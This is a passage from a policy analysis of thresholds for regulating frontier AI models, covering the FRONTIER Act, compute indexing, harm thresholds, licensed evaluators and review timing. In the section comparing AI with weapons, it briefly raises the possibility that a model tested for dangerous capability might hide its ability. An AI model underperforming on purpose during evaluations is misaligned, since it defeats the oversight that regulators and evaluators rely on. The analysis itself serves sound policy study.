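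The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, also starts from 10²⁶ operations, but it would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce change that value by regulation, along with the revenue and spending thresholds for larger developers. The Under Secretary would have to review all of these thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. A new value could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The House referred the bill to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

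The Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, however. The bill calls for values that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and requires the official to consider improvements in algorithms. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official would need a new law from Congress to do that. The restriction reassures small companies, but technical change may require lowering the thresholds as well as raising them.

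### How far out a number is when it arrives

Suppose the quantity that a threshold measures grows by a factor of *g* each year, and changing the threshold takes *T* years. If officials choose a value that fits conditions when they begin, it will be off by a factor of *g*^*T* when it takes effect.

| Delay | Speed doubling every 18 months (*g* ≈ 1.6) | Training compute of leading models (*g* ≈ 4.5) |
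|---|---|---|
| 3 months, the interval in one indexing proposal | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 years, a two-year review cycle plus 180 days | 3.2 | 43 |
| 7 years, the time it took to replace MTOPS | 25 | 37,000 |

The FRONTIER Act's timetable could therefore leave a threshold for leading models off by a factor of about 43, not counting the time needed to draft a regulation and collect comments. Officials who want to stay within a factor of two have ln 2 ÷ ln *g* years to act, where *g* is the annual growth factor. That is 18 months if speed doubles every 18 months, but about five and a half months at the growth rate of training compute. Heim and Koessler recommended that officials check "at least every couple of months" whether a compute threshold needs updating, which would leave some time to act.

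Officials can reduce the error by setting the threshold at the value they expect to be right when it takes effect. Suppose they forecast that training compute will grow 4.5-fold a year for two and a half years, and so multiply the threshold by 43. If compute grows only threefold a year, they should have multiplied it by 16, and the threshold will be too high by a factor of 2.8. If they had left the threshold unchanged, it would have been too low by a factor of 16. Even a poor forecast can therefore be better than none, although officials may accept an industry forecast without checking it, as happened with the American computer limits.

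Capability thresholds have no common unit that grows by a steady factor, but delays in updating them matter too. Officials who reviewed their tests every two years could have missed all eight months in which ARC-AGI-3 distinguished among advanced models.

### Thresholds that follow the largest models

Indexing removes most of the delay. Under the version Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator would identify the largest existing model every three months. For the next three months, extra duties would apply to any new model that exceeded it or came within a set distance of it. Kumar and Manning considered distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would put the threshold at about a third, a tenth and a thirtieth of the largest model's training compute.

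The proposal responds to a common complaint about fixed values. In October 2026 David Sacks objected that a draft bill written by Anthropic, which treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Some supporters of regulation also want it to cover few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to rise over time so that it affects only a few systems.

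*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced models before release, quantified the same concern. It estimated that a model with the capabilities implied by 10²⁶ operations cost more than $150 million to train in 2024 and would cost $1 million by 2028, a fall of about 3.5-fold a year. It concluded that a regulator that kept the threshold unchanged would eventually be supervising anyone with a few chips. But part of the fall comes from better algorithms, which reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. Many of the cheaper models would therefore stay below 10²⁶ and escape review. Raising the threshold would reduce the regulator's workload but leave those models unreviewed.

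The main trouble with indexing is that a model doesn't become less dangerous when someone else trains a larger one. If the largest models grow 4.5-fold a year, today's largest model will be below a tenth of the new record in about 18 months. If that model could help someone make a biological weapon, a careless company that trained an equally capable one two years later would have no extra duties.

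Supporters can reply that regulators most need early notice of abilities nobody has seen before. Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the current frontier the most important to cover, because their capabilities are hard to predict. They would also let officials override an automatic value as they learn which models are risky. A relative threshold is therefore a good way to decide which models to examine first, but it is poorly suited to deciding which need protection against theft or misuse, because those safeguards should depend on what a model can do.

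### A low filter followed by an assessment

Heim and Koessler would use compute to select models for testing, and use the test results to help decide which safeguards apply. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise gives compute, capability and risk thresholds separate functions, and warns against making high-stakes decisions on compute alone. The United States Environmental Protection Agency already regulates pollution this way, carrying out a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

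A filter that imposes only light duties also gives companies less reason to avoid it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a concern that companies will stay just below 10²⁶ operations or restructure to avoid the revenue threshold. Nvidia's chips for China show that companies will design products to stay under a threshold when exceeding it would shut them out of a market, but few would build a weaker model just to avoid a notification and some tests.

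The filter can still create a lot of work. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply 23 new models above 10²⁶ in 2027 and 40 above 10²⁵. If each assessment took one team 78 days, the length of METR's work at Anthropic, it would take about five teams working all year to assess the models above 10²⁶ and eight or nine to assess all those above 10²⁵.

A more serious objection is that officials may have too much discretion in the assessment. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the Trump administration's framework for advanced models as a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A company in that position cannot know what it has to prove, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike.

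Evaluators can limit this discretion by agreeing on the test and the passing score before they see any results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends this and gives the example of a threshold at which a model can write code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10 percent of the time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a threshold is specific enough if several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion about a model.

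Agreement among evaluators doesn't make the chosen score the right one. An attacker whose code works 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many attempts the victim's defenses allow. Tests fixed in advance can also miss new risks, which is partly why Anthropic abandoned them. A reasonable compromise is to fix the test for each model before the assessment and revise it before the next model.

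### Thresholds stated as harm

A law can also state its threshold as an amount of harm. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic's draft uses similar figures for a narrower purpose. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

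TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) jokes that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths wouldn't be a problem. This objection applies to every numeric threshold, but it matters less here because nobody can predict a future cyberattack's damage to within a million dollars.

The bigger difficulty is that the figures measure only how bad an incident would be, while words such as "foreseeable" and "material" cover how likely it is. Suppose two evaluators agree that a model could help kill several hundred people, but one puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year and the other at 1 in 100,000. The harm is well above 50 deaths in both cases, but that figure doesn't help them decide whether the risk is material. Heim and Koessler consider risk estimates the ideal basis for choosing safeguards, but too immature to determine the choice, because there is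 little historical data and a vast number of possible scenarios. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would also assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which requires another uncertain estimate.

Harm thresholds go out of date slowly. With inflation of 3 percent a year, a $1 billion threshold would need to rise to only $1.23 billion after seven years to keep pace, and the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe doesn't depend on chips or algorithms. The FRONTIER Act therefore loses little by giving the Under Secretary no power to adjust these figures. A legislature can define the harm once and leave others to work out which capabilities could cause it.

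### Licensed evaluators that write the tests

Under the FRONTIER Act, private organizations would do much of that work. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent evaluator licensed by the Under Secretary. Each license applicant would propose its own tests and methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would revoke the license if technical change made the methods obsolete. Congress would not have to approve individual tests, and evaluators could replace any that stopped being useful.

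This arrangement avoids one obstacle that kept the significant quantity unchanged, because developers would pay for stricter checks and governments would not.

It also gives evaluators a reason to please the developers. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft, which has no licensing, to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The House bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a license if approved models turn out to be unsafe.

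That threat is weak when disasters are rare. Suppose a lax evaluator approves models that together have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The evaluator has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, and in that time it could win customers from stricter competitors. The Under Secretary would need another way to detect poor evaluations, such as repeating a random sample of the tests.

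New institutions also take time to build. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office called the state's standards for outside AI audits the first in the nation. The state has until January 2029 to get its registry of auditors fully running, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. If training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, by then the largest models will use more than 20 times as much as today's.

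### Triggers for an early review

A regulator could also schedule regular reviews and hold an extra one when something important changes. Heim and Koessler suggest more frequent reviews if algorithms or the price of computation improve faster. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to state in their safety frameworks what would prompt an update. For capability thresholds, useful triggers would include a serious incident, near-maximum scores on a main test, and a small model that matches the dangerous abilities of a much larger one.

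A trigger is itself a threshold, so people can argue about whether a model has reached it. METR and Anthropic could not settle whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, and a trigger based on that pace would have caused the same dispute. But a false alarm does much less harm when the only consequence is a review. Officials can therefore set triggers low and accept that some reviews will lead to no change.

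The review has to be fast, though. Under the simplified formula for test scores, a rise from 0.7 to 99.3 percent takes 10 units of ability. If ability rises steadily and this takes eight months, about as long as it took on ARC-AGI-3, the gain is 1.25 units a month. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes 2.8 units, or a little over two months. Even if the review began at 20 percent, a rule with a 180-day wait would take effect too late. An early trigger therefore needs temporary safeguards while officials decide.

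### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Evaluators have to infer an AI model's capability from tests, whereas inspectors can weigh plutonium and a manufacturer can count a chip's operations. Failures on these tests are hard to interpret. If a model fails a task in 60 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, someone who could try 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. This calculation assumes that the evaluators used the model as skillfully as an attacker would and that the model wasn't hiding its ability.

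A model's capability can also change after the test. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise capability as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At recent growth rates, that equals one or two years of growth in the size of the largest models. They suggest a roughly tenfold safety margin for such future improvements, which would cover the lower estimate but not the higher one.

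Weapons thresholds have a milder version of this problem. A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, and a skilled designer needs less plutonium than a beginner. But physics limits these differences, and engineers can calculate the effect of a lighter warhead. No comparable formula predicts how much more capable a model will become when someone connects it to a new software tool.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring a new risk assessment after a "substantial modification," which can include adding a feature or releasing a model's weights. The developer can report its own changes, but once the weights are public, anyone can modify the model without telling the developer or the government. Before release, an evaluator therefore has to consider what others could do to the model, whereas a nuclear inspector can return the next month and weigh the material again.

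Export controls also apply at a convenient moment, when a company wants to ship something, but an AI model can be dangerous inside the company that built it, before any sale. Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, is closer to IAEA inspections than to an export license.

### Which procedure suits which part

Some researchers prefer to rely mainly on disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Transparency laws still need thresholds to determine who must disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents such laws partly as a way out of an "evidence dilemma," in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

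The dilemma is less severe if each part of a rule can change at its own speed. Legislators can define the harm, because that definition will last for years. Officials can better choose which models to examine by using an index they recalculate every three months, provided they can add smaller models when they find a reason to. An agency can describe the dangerous capabilities by regulation, then tighten or loosen the descriptions every year or after a trigger. Evaluators need to be able to change the tests and passing scores for each new model.

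Expiry dates suit tests best because tests go out of date fastest. A passing score could lapse after six months unless evaluators showed that the test still distinguished safe models from dangerous ones.

The effect of an expiry date depends on whether a restriction or a permission expires. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order restricting a model would end after 45 or 90 days, depending on its type. The government could renew a 90-day order only with a fresh finding of danger, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. This protects companies from restrictions that are no longer justified. Under the American encryption rule of 1996, by contrast, companies would have lost their permission to export 56-bit products after two years if the government had done nothing.

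The encryption rule is the better model for capability tests. If a passing score expired, officials would treat new models as above the threshold until evaluators had a working test. Some harmless models would temporarily be subject to unnecessary safeguards, and an evaluator could use the delay to demand higher fees. But developers would have a strong reason to help produce better tests, whereas they would benefit from delay if an expired score left new models unrestricted.
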